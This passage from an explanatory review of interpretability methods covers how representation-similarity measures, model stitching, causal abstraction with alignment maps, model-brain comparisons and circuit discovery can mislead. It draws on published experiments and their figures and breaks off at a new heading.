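2. Shuffle the images, so that each caption belongs to the wrong image. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the vision model.
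3. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers again and record the new highest score, whichever pair it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Sort the original highest score together with all the shuffled ones, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. If the original score is above the threshold, report (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold). Otherwise report 0.

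For instance, a best score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score of 1 remains 1.

The third step makes the comparison fair by including the search in the baseline. Shuffling the images for only the best-matching pair of layers would leave the search out, and so would testing every pair separately. If 144 unrelated pairs were independent, about seven would exceed a 5% threshold by chance, and the analyst would report the best of them. In a test on random numbers, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest score still grew with the number of layers when they calibrated each pair separately, but stayed stable when they calibrated the highest score itself.

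Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the resemblance between a model's own layers. Shuffling each layer separately would remove that resemblance, so the search would have more independent candidates than the real search does.

The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable when there is no real relationship. If the images came in groups, such as several photographs of one event, the analyst would need to account for those groups when shuffling.

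### What survives

Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration to 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as in the original study. The table shows the correlation between how well a language model predicts text and how similar it is to the vision models. Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after rotating one model's representations to fit the other's as closely as possible. The researchers computed it for only 48 combinations because it is slow to calibrate.

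| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the trend in mutual nearest neighbours hardly changed, as expected from the small effect of the search, but the trend in CKA became much weaker. Unbiased CKA, whose formula already removes the average chance score, still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration. This suggests that the layer search also contributed to the original trend.

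All 204 combinations were more similar than chance at the 5% level, on CKA as well as on mutual nearest neighbours, so images and text still seem to have some overall geometry in common. The evidence that this overall similarity increases as language models improve largely disappeared, but the correlation was still 0.45, so the table alone doesn't rule out some convergence.

Gröger and colleagues also tested a version of CKA in which only very close inputs count. Its raw scores were near 1, but fell to about zero after calibration. The models therefore seem to place the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues propose an *Aristotelian* Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse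 need not hold.

### How local a neighbourhood is

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the surviving agreement is local. Ten neighbours are about 1% of the 1,024 inputs. If the collection contains only a few pictures of cars, both models may pick them as neighbours because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the vision model might choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car.

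They tested this by comparing the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA while increasing the number of images and captions to search. With 1,024 to choose from, the score was 0.135 for k = 10 and 0.058 for k = 1. With 15 million, the scores fell to 0.008 and 0.001. A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million at that size, but it means the two models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred.

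With k fixed, the test becomes stricter as the collection grows, so some decline is expected. Koepke and colleagues therefore ran the same test on pairs of models that both process images or both process text. Their scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Some pairs were closely related, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, but others were vision models with different training methods, so similarity between related models is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

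The agreement between images and text was stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection as the collection grew. Similarly, with a million items to search, the trend with language ability vanished at k = 10 but returned when k was 1% of the collection. Shuffling cannot reveal this problem, because it tests whether any relationship exists, not how detailed it is. The calibrated result therefore supports claims about broad neighbourhoods, such as animals or vehicles, more than claims about fine distinctions.

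The original trend has also been less consistent in newer language models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 newer models to see whether a line relating ability to similarity with DINOv2, fitted to older models, could predict their similarity. When ability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, the line predicted worse than the newer models' average did. It still had some predictive value for two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction. The vision models were kept fixed, so the test doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved.

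Longer captions do not remove the difference between images and text. On a standard set of labelled photographs, agreement between vision and language models stopped rising at around 100 to 250 words per caption. At that point it was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), but only 51–58% when measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which here compares the distances between inputs. Koepke and colleagues attribute the higher CKA figure to a few broad directions of variation that both kinds of model share.

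Even the inputs don't pair off uniquely, since a photograph can have many accurate captions and a caption can fit many photographs. When Koepke and colleagues added several generated captions per image, or several images per caption, the mutual nearest neighbours score fell, even when they counted any item from the right source as a match. They treat this as a weakness of the score, because the fall partly reflects how densely each kind of data covers the same scenes.

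### Measures chosen because they track behaviour

Because different measures give different answers, analysts need a reason to prefer one. A common proposal is to choose the measure that best reflects how models behave. In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested CKA, Procrustes distance and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the method behind SVCCA. They checked whether the scores responded to changes that affect a model's function but not to those that don't. The changes included training from a new random seed and deleting some of the main directions of variation.

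Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) wanted a more detailed test because two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, they compared nine measures of internal similarity with ten measures of behaviour (their discussion counts eight and nine) across 19 vision models and 20 sets of images. They mostly used each model's second-to-last layer, so they did not search for the best pair of layers.

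For each set of images, Bo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's activations and recorded how it classified new images. The behavioural measures compared these classifications, for example by checking whether two models got the same images wrong. They then calculated how well each internal measure predicted which models behaved alike. The average correlations were 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.53 for RSA. The averages were much lower for CCA (0.22) and for *linear predictivity* (0.30), which measures how well a fitted linear map predicts one model's activations from the other's.

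Mutual nearest neighbours was not among the three measures that stood out. The behaviour-based test thus favours measures of overall geometry, the kind whose trend with language ability mostly disappeared after calibration. The two results are compatible, because a measure can distinguish vision models well even if the score expected by chance rises with width.

The 19 models included untrained ones, which behave differently from trained models. A measure could therefore do well in this test largely by separating the two groups, and Procrustes distance separated them very clearly. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore finer differences. The behaviour also came from classifiers trained on the activations being compared, so the measurements of behaviour and of activations were not fully independent.

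Selecting a measure by how well it matches behaviour is also a problem if an analyst then uses it as evidence about how models work inside. Suppose two programs sort lists by different methods but always return the same result. In a test based on behaviour, a measure that distinguishes the methods would score worse than one that overlooks them, because the outputs are identical. Such a test therefore favours measures that miss the internal differences that behaviour doesn't reveal.

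If the analyst then gets a high CKA score for two new models, they can reasonably predict that the models will behave alike. The prediction can fail, so it tests the measure. But the analyst cannot add the score to the behavioural evidence as a second, independent reason to think that the models use the same method. The analyst chose CKA because it agreed with behaviour, and it would have been just as good a choice if the models behaved alike for different internal reasons.

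Bo and colleagues recognise that networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, and they don't require a good internal measure to match behaviour exactly. To support a claim that goes beyond behaviour, an analyst would need to show that the measure can tell apart models known to produce the same outputs by different methods.

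## Maps fitted between a network and another system

CKA and mutual nearest neighbours are fixed formulas, but linear predictivity and many other comparisons depend on a fitted alignment map. The analyst trains the map until one system can stand in for another, then reports the success as evidence that the two are alike. The second system may be another network, a human-written algorithm, or an animal's brain.

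Whether a fitted map finds a match depends on how flexible the map is. A fixed map fails even when two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. If the map can be any function, it can do the second system's computation itself, so its success is not evidence about the first.

### Joining two networks

*Model stitching* joins the lower part of one trained network, the sender, to the upper part of another, the receiver. The analyst freezes both parts and trains a small layer between them, the stitch. The stitch is usually affine, meaning it multiplies the sender's activations by a matrix of weights and adds constants. If the combined network is about as accurate as the receiver alone, the analyst counts the two layers joined by the stitch as similar.

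Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study whether image networks learn equivalent representations. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) distinguished two ways to fit the stitch. *Task loss matching*, which became the usual choice, adjusts it to improve the combined network's answers. *Direct matching* adjusts it to reproduce the activations that the receiving network's own lower layers produce for the same input.

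In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues expected each layer to match only its near neighbours, but they could join late layers to much earlier ones with high accuracy. One explanation they considered was that networks keep more detail about an image than researchers had assumed.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether measures of similarity rate each layer of a network as most similar to itself, as any such measure should. They also tested whether the measures match each layer to the layer in the same position in another network of the same design. They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small transformers on a standard set of labelled photographs, changing only the starting weights. The table shows how often each measure picked the right layer. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the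 time for the ResNets, which have 8 layers to choose from, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have 12.

| Measure | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Other ResNet | Other transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Distance left after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
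| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Stitching a layer to itself only requires a map that leaves the activations unchanged, and training started from such a map. Task loss matching still scored some other layer higher than the layer itself for about a third of the ResNet layers and three quarters of the transformer layers.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the stitch was producing activations that were unlike the receiver's normal ones but still led to the right answers. They trained detectors to recognise unfamiliar activations at each layer. For most pairs of layers, the detectors distinguished stitched activations from normal ones, often perfectly, even though the combined network was very accurate. Even an affine stitch between two of these transformers, which use 192 numbers per image patch, has 37,056 adjustable weights.

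Direct matching uses the same affine maps and changes only the fitting objective, which doesn't use the labels. The accuracy of the combined network is therefore a more independent test. Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether each measure tracked how well a simple classifier could use the layers. Across all their settings, the rank correlations for accuracy after direct matching were between 0.86 and 0.98, compared with 0.63 to 0.99 for CKA. But direct matching found the corresponding layer of another transformer only 12% of the time, barely better than guessing.

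### Networks that use different information

Even a stitch that behaves well can join networks that have learned different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed this with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In their main data set, every digit had its own colour, so a network could classify the images by either shape or colour. They trained one network on images with random colours, where only the digit predicted the label, and another on images where only the colour did. Both networks were over 98% accurate on the main data set.

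They then stitched the colour network to the digit network, training and testing the stitch on the main data set. At every layer they tried, the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone. The two networks were similar by the usual standard, although one had learned to ignore the digits and the other the colours.

The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a sender on plain patches of colour, stitched it to a receiver trained on grey digits, and used only the patches to train and test the stitch. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own digits. They also replaced the sender with random numbers, drawing one random vector for each of the ten classes and making 6,000 noisy copies of each. These stitched to a digit network just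 as well.

The results varied more by layer in larger networks (ResNet-50). One network was trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and another on *stylised* photographs, whose altered textures force it to rely on shape. A third was trained to recognise ten kinds of bird from pictures of their songs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Receiver alone |
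|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs to stylised | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised photographs to ordinary | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| Ten kinds of photograph to birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise to ordinary photographs | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

The column before the classifier is the least informative. A ResNet's classifier is a linear layer, and a linear stitch followed by a linear classifier is another linear classifier. The stitch can therefore undo whatever the receiver learned and fit a new classifier to the sender's activations. The birdsong network passes only in this column, so its success shows only that the sender separates ten kinds of photograph. The result for noise is harder to dismiss because it also holds at earlier layers, where the activations must still pass through much of the receiver.

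Smith and colleagues think that stitching works in these cases mainly because the sender's activations fall into well-separated groups. The stitch only has to map each group to a region that the receiver assigns to the right class. When they added noise to make the groups overlap, accuracy fell. They also stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, especially in later layers.

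Direct matching might not prevent the error either. When colour and digit always agree, an affine map could send the centre of each colour group to the centre of the matching digit group. The receiver would then get fairly normal activations and classify them correctly.

The two papers disagree about failed stitches. Balogh and Jelasity regard failure under task loss matching as good evidence that two layers are not functionally similar, because even this permissive method could not join them. Smith and colleagues point out that training may have missed a good map. A failure is therefore convincing only after a thorough search. Smith and colleagues trained their larger stitches for only 20 passes through the data and did not tune the settings, so the 4.8% for noise before the first block might rise with more training or tuning.

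The 2025 paper *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* criticises the standard method for overlooking *invariances*, the changes to an input that a network ignores. The colour network ignores the digit, but this has no visible effect in data where the digit never changes without the colour. A researcher could reveal this invariance without stitching by showing both networks a 7 on the background that normally goes with a 3.

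### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Researchers also use fitted maps to test hypotheses about how a network solves a task. In *causal abstraction*, they write the hypothesis as an algorithm with named intermediate steps. The network implements the algorithm if changing an intermediate value has the same effect in both.

Suppose the input is four letters, and the answer is "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. The proposed algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches, stores the result as L, and then compares L with the right pair. An *interchange intervention* runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but replaces L with its value from another input, the source:

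- The base is A A B C. The left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is "no".
- The source is D E F F. The left pair does not match and the right pair does, so the answer is again "no".
- With L taken from the source and everything else from the base, neither pair counts as matching, so the answer becomes "yes".

The researcher then does the same to the network by running it on both inputs, copying the part of a layer that supposedly stores L from the source run into the base run, and letting the remaining layers finish. If the network outputs "yes", it matches the algorithm. The test is demanding because the network would output "no" for either input by itself. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If they match on 920 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 92%.

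A network may spread L over many neurons, so there may be no obvious part to copy. The researcher applies an invertible alignment map to the layer's activations, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and uses the inverse map to convert the result back to activations. The standard method, *distributed alignment search*, trains the map so that the network's answers after the swaps agree with the algorithm's. The accuracy then measures the agreement that the map was trained to produce.

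### Why an unlimited map always succeeds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this procedure can't fail if the map may be any invertible function. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
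- For every layer and every possible answer, some activations of that layer lead to that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task counts as an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps of values taken from actual inputs, which are the swaps researchers use in practice.

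The proof builds the map so that any one of its output numbers identifies the input. Every input produces a different pattern of activations, and there are far more real numbers than inputs, so the map can give each pattern its own value in every output position. The value of any step in the algorithm can then be determined from a single output number, because the input determines every step.

Suppose A A B C has the serial number 0.31 in both of two positions, and D E F F has 0.74 in both. Copying the first position from D E F F into A A B C gives the pair (0.74, 0.31), which no ordinary input produces. The pair identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's answer after the swap, which is "yes". The inverse map must turn this pair back into activations, but nothing so far determines which ones. The proof uses activations that lead the network to answer "yes". The third assumption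 guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them to use different ones for every pair.

The inverse map is thus a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network's own intermediate steps don't matter as long as they lose no information. After a swap, the network only has to turn well-chosen activations into an answer.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows only that such a map exists. To test whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences about two people. If a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with Kristi giving a mango to someone, the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person introduced, and names the other.

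The researchers used invertible neural networks as alignment maps. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at every model size when the language models still had random weights. The researchers also found less accurate alignments for the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. In a separate experiment on whether pairs of items match, a map for an untrained network reached over 80% accuracy.

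The theorem does not cover untrained networks, since they don't solve the task. They can still score 100% because interchange intervention accuracy counts only the answers after a swap, when the map can determine the activations. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel, and the network gives the same poor answers as it would without the map. An untrained network is also the natural null baseline for this procedure, and when it scores 100%, a trained network cannot score higher.

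Flexible maps also removed an apparent difference between layers. In the task about matching pairs, linear maps were much less accurate at the network's third layer, which suggested that the intermediate results were easier to locate in earlier layers. Non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in all three layers.

In practice, however, one proposed algorithm stayed at around 50% accuracy, the level of guessing, with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first item and does the rest in a single step. The researchers' further tests suggested that the information was present but their maps were too small to use it. A low score can therefore also result from a map that is too small.

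### Why held-out data did not expose the problem

Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on swaps not used in training, so the maps had not just memorised individual examples. But these swaps had the same structure as the training ones. A flexible map can learn how an untrained model encodes a set of names, compute their order in the sentence, and output activations that produce the right name. It can still do this when familiar names appear in a new sentence.

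Testing on held-out data can show whether the map and the network together follow the algorithm, but not which of them computes the answers. A map that computes the answers itself can also do well on inputs it wasn't fitted to.

Accuracy on the test sentences was low when they had no names in common with the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues conclude that tests of generalisation should be central to causal abstraction. Such tests would detect maps that depend on particular names, but a map trained on enough names might learn a rule that also covers new ones. It would then still be unclear whether the network followed that rule before the map was added.

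### Limiting the map

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can rotate and mix the activations, but it can't store an arbitrary table of answers. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this encouraging, but say they cannot give a formal reason for preferring linear maps. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

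The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly, which is something researchers want to find out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix as counterevidence. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as linear. A circle lies in a plane, so a linear map can find the whole circle if it uses two dimensions, but it can't straighten it into a line.

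*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network and make them look like one causal feature. Its example is an invented grammar rule in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, so a competent language model shouldn't follow it.

Suppose one direction in a layer controls the verb, with negative values leading to "is" and positive values to "are". Another direction is −3 for a masculine subject and 3 for a feminine one, but no later layer uses it. The values for gender and number are (−3, −1) for "the man" and (3, −1) for "the woman". A 45-degree rotation makes the diagonal between the two directions a single coordinate. Copying that coordinate from "the woman" to "the man" adds 3, half of their difference in gender, to both values for "the man". They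 become (0, 2), and the network continues with "are". The copying has made gender affect the verb, although it has no effect on the verb in the original network.

In this example, a more careful choice of swaps would expose the error. The invented rule requires "are" after any feminine subject, but copying the coordinate from one feminine subject to another changes nothing, so the network still outputs "is". In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues also found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Makelov and colleagues had described a related illusion in 2024, in which a swap works through a direction that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions is not a fault in itself. Their reply has less force against *Parasite Features*, where the directions that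 steer the output are active in normal use.

Another proposal is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers had already argued about this for *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Some measured how much a probe could memorise, and others reported its accuracy together with its complexity. Neither approach settled the argument, because nobody knew how much added complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. If a linear map scores 85% and a much larger one scores 98%, an analyst has no theory for deciding whether the extra 13 points justify the larger map.

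More recent work adds other restrictions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three. Each low-level variable may belong to only one step of the algorithm, a separate test penalises maps that hide real causal influence, and researchers change several steps at once to check how they interact. The paper acknowledges that a sufficiently complex map could still pass. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compares algorithms without naming them, uses linear maps that can't lengthen a vector. Such a map can't amplify a faint trace of information, but it can still be a rotation, so the limit alone would not exclude the example about gender.

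*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Establishing that also requires an alignment that assigns separate parts of the network to separate variables.

### Letting animals set the limit

All these limits come from the analyst's assumptions. Neuroscientists who compare networks with brains may be able to base the limits on how brains differ from one another instead. They have usually fitted linear maps from brain recordings to a model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that some critics find these maps too permissive and others find them too restrictive.

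Thobani and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Brain Comparison using Inter-Animal Transforms*, choose the maps by studying the animals first. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the responses of the same brain area in several animals to the same stimuli.
2. Fit maps of different kinds, from strict to flexible, to predict one animal's responses from another's.
3. Keep the strictest kind that still predicts accurately.
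4. Use only this kind of map to compare a model with the animals, in both directions.

For instance, pairing single neurons might explain 40% of the variation between animals, linear maps 80%, and deep networks 81%. The analyst would then use linear maps, because the extra flexibility of deep networks adds little when relating two brains. Mapping in both directions also matters, because a model with a huge number of varied features could predict a brain well simply because some of them happen to match the brain's, but the brain would then predict the model poorly.

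Thobani and colleagues applied the method to a simulated population of networks, to mice and to humans. In the simulated population, the maps were specific enough to reflect the networks' activation function, the non-linear step that each neuron applies to its input. The chosen maps aligned the same brain area across subjects while still distinguishing different areas. The researchers conclude that maps can predict accurately and still distinguish between mechanisms.

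An analyst can remove one source of circularity by choosing the kind of map from comparisons between animals, before looking at the model. The analyst still has to fit each map's weights to the model and the animal, and so needs to test them on new stimuli. The procedure also assumes that the animals share a mechanism. If two mice solved a task differently, a map flexible enough to relate them would be too flexible for judging a model.

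In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) instead use variation between individuals to set the pass mark. In Turing's original test, a machine passes if people can't distinguish its behaviour from a human's. The NeuroAI Turing Test also requires the model's internal activity to be as close to a brain's as one brain's activity is to another's. The analyst picks a distance measure and computes it between every two brains, then between the model and each brain. If the average distance between brains is 0.30, a model whose average distance from the brains is 0.45 fails, and one at 0.30 passes. The paper argues for adopting this standard more than it reports experimental results.

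A pass mark based on how far real brains are from each other is much easier to interpret than an isolated score of 0.7. But the analyst still has to choose the measure of distance, and a measure that misses important differences between a model and a brain will also miss them between brains. Noisy recordings can make brains look further apart than they are, which makes the test too easy unless the analyst corrects for the noise. A model could also be at a normal distance from every brain but differ from all of them in the same way, one in which brains never differ from each other.

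### A reference population for AI models

The closest equivalent for AI models is a set of networks that differ only in their random seeds. Such sets exist for small language models; *PolyPythias* (2025), for example, studies fifty training runs. A researcher could find the strictest maps that relate corresponding layers across these runs, check that the same maps do not relate layers with different roles, and only then compare a new model with the set.

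The ten ResNets that Balogh and Jelasity trained show what a reference set might look like. Task loss matching and direct matching both used affine maps on these networks, but task loss matching often failed to identify even a layer with itself, while direct matching never failed to do so. A reference set would therefore have to determine how analysts fit the maps as well as which maps they may use.

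A test of a fitting procedure should also include networks that ought to fail. The untrained Pythia models and the network that classified digits by colour are good candidates, because researchers know what they lack. A procedure that relates trained runs to one another but also accepts these networks is too permissive, however well it predicts activations.

Deciding which networks belong to the population is harder. Unlike a species such as mice, a set of networks is defined by the researcher, who chooses their data, design and size. If all the runs share one design, the maps may reject a model that computes the same things in a different arrangement. Adding more designs requires more flexible maps, which at some point may accept almost any model as a match. The largest models are also too expensive to train many times, so their reference set would have to come from smaller models that may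 work differently.

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements an algorithm, but variation between seeds only shows how networks relate to each other. The reference set would need networks that are known to implement the algorithm. Researchers can build small ones by setting the weights by hand, then check whether a kind of map fits the algorithm to them but not to networks built to work differently. Whether the same limits on the map suit a large language model depends on whether it stores its intermediate results in a similar way, which is what the researcher was trying to find out.

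## Circuits, and what counts as the same task or algorithm

In causal abstraction, researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in a network. Researchers who study *circuits* usually start with a behaviour instead, look for the model's components and connections that produce it, and then ask what algorithm these carry out. They don't have to guess the algorithm in advance, but they still have to decide which prompts count as examples of the same behaviour.

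### One task, one circuit

*Indirect object identification* is a much-studied behaviour. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers write hundreds of sentences like this, with different names and places, and look for the circuit that completes them.

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual procedure for finding a circuit. For each prompt, researchers estimate how much the model's answer depends on each connection between two components. They average the estimates over all prompts, rank the connections, and keep just enough of the top ones to reproduce the behaviour. Because of the averaging, the procedure returns a single circuit even if different prompts rely on different connections.

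Researchers then test the circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it with activity from a different prompt. If m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a chosen wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that they have replaced the activity of every component. If m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 for nothing, faithfulness is 0.75. It can also be negative or greater than 1.

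Rai and colleagues tested whether a faithful circuit must correspond to a single mechanism by mixing two tasks, addition and *entity binding*. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of the boxes. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits containing the top 5% of connections in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
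|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit worked for the other task, but the circuit from the mixture worked for both. Of the mixture circuit's connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit and 2% in neither. The procedure had combined parts of two mechanisms, and the faithfulness scores did not reveal this.

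### Variants of the same task

Few researchers would mix addition and entity binding by accident, but a single task might also involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. In one variant of indirect object identification, the sentence mentions three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if, on the other variant, it was less faithful than that variant's own circuit by more than an estimate of the noise.

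The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs both circuits transferred, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. For indirect object identification, the counts were 3, 14 and 4.

Transfer is difficult to use as a criterion for "the same task" because many of the results are one-way. In one case, a circuit for sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but the circuit for two did not handle three. Sameness should hold in both directions, and if A is the same as B, and B the same as C, then A should be the same as C. The results for entity-binding prompts in Qwen 2.5 7B show why this second requirement may fail. Circuits for neighbouring positions in the list of objects had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.76 (the connections in both circuits divided by those in either), but the overlap for the first and eighth positions was 0.41. The circuit for the first position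 had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. An analyst who grouped neighbours because they were similar would also group the first and eighth positions.

The count of failed transfers may be too high. Rai and colleagues estimated the noise by resampling the test prompts, but resampling the prompts used for discovery could also produce a different circuit. A stricter baseline would compare two circuits found on separate samples of the same variant. Sampling variation in discovery is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one from 0.93 to 0.27, but it could account for some of the smaller drops.

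### Grouping prompts by their circuits

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. They record which connections matter for each prompt, compress each record to 20 numbers, and use k-means clustering to group prompts with similar records. They then find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method also did fairly well on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. Between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups showed a boundary between variants in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the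 method was not consistently better than random grouping.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, go further and trace a separate circuit for every prompt. They start from the model's *attention heads*, components that move information from one token to another. A head computes how much one token should draw on another by multiplying the activations of both by a matrix of learned weights. This matrix can be broken down into pairs of directions, and earlier components influence the head by adding to the activations along these directions.

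For each pair of tokens that a head connects, the method ranks these contributions and removes them, largest first, until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the *signals* that caused the attention. The method then repeats this for the heads that sent them, and continues back through the model.

Franco and colleagues applied this to indirect object identification with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. The answer, "Mary", is the second name in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", and the first if the sentence begins "Mary and John". They clustered the circuits by how many signals each pair shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia 160M, they formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording.

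The two groups in GPT-2 use many of the same components. A head in layer 9 copies the answer to the output in both groups, but the signals that direct its attention are very different. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. In the other order, that mark would pick out the wrong name, so the layer 9 head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive only. For 63% of the signals in GPT-2, the description fitted the signal's strongest examples significantly better than it fitted random text.

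Whether the name orders use "the same circuit" therefore depends on whether the analyst compares the two circuits' components, which would look similar, or their signals, which differ in an important way.

### Whether regrouping removes the circle

In the usual procedure, the analyst's idea of the task determines which prompts share a circuit. Both methods reverse this by regrouping the prompts, so that similarity between circuits determines which prompts belong to the same task. If the analyst then reports that the groups have different circuits, the result is circular, like grouping pupils by their maths marks and then reporting that the groups differ in maths. There may also be no single correct grouping of prompts.

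Regrouping can still produce real findings when something outside the circuits confirms the groups. Franco and colleagues did not use name order to cluster the circuits, so the clean split by name order in GPT-2 is informative. Rai and colleagues didn't give their method the task labels either, and they measured faithfulness on held-out prompts. But for variants of one task, they set the number of groups to the number of variants they had written, so the number of groups was not a finding.

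Franco and colleagues used another outside check on a multilingual model, mGPT. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with the difference in their syntax and at 0.88 with how distantly related they are, both taken from a linguistic database. The database is independent of the model, but four languages give only six pairs, which is very little data for a correlation.

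These checks work because researchers already had labels for the groups. A group of prompts that matches no known label may be the method's most interesting result, but it is also the hardest to confirm. One test would be to use the group's circuit to predict which new prompts should belong to it, write those prompts, and see whether the circuit is faithful on them.

Regrouping also complicates comparisons between models. These prompts group by name order in GPT-2 small and by wording in Pythia 160M, so a single "indirect object circuit" for each model averages over different groups.

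### Several explanations of one model

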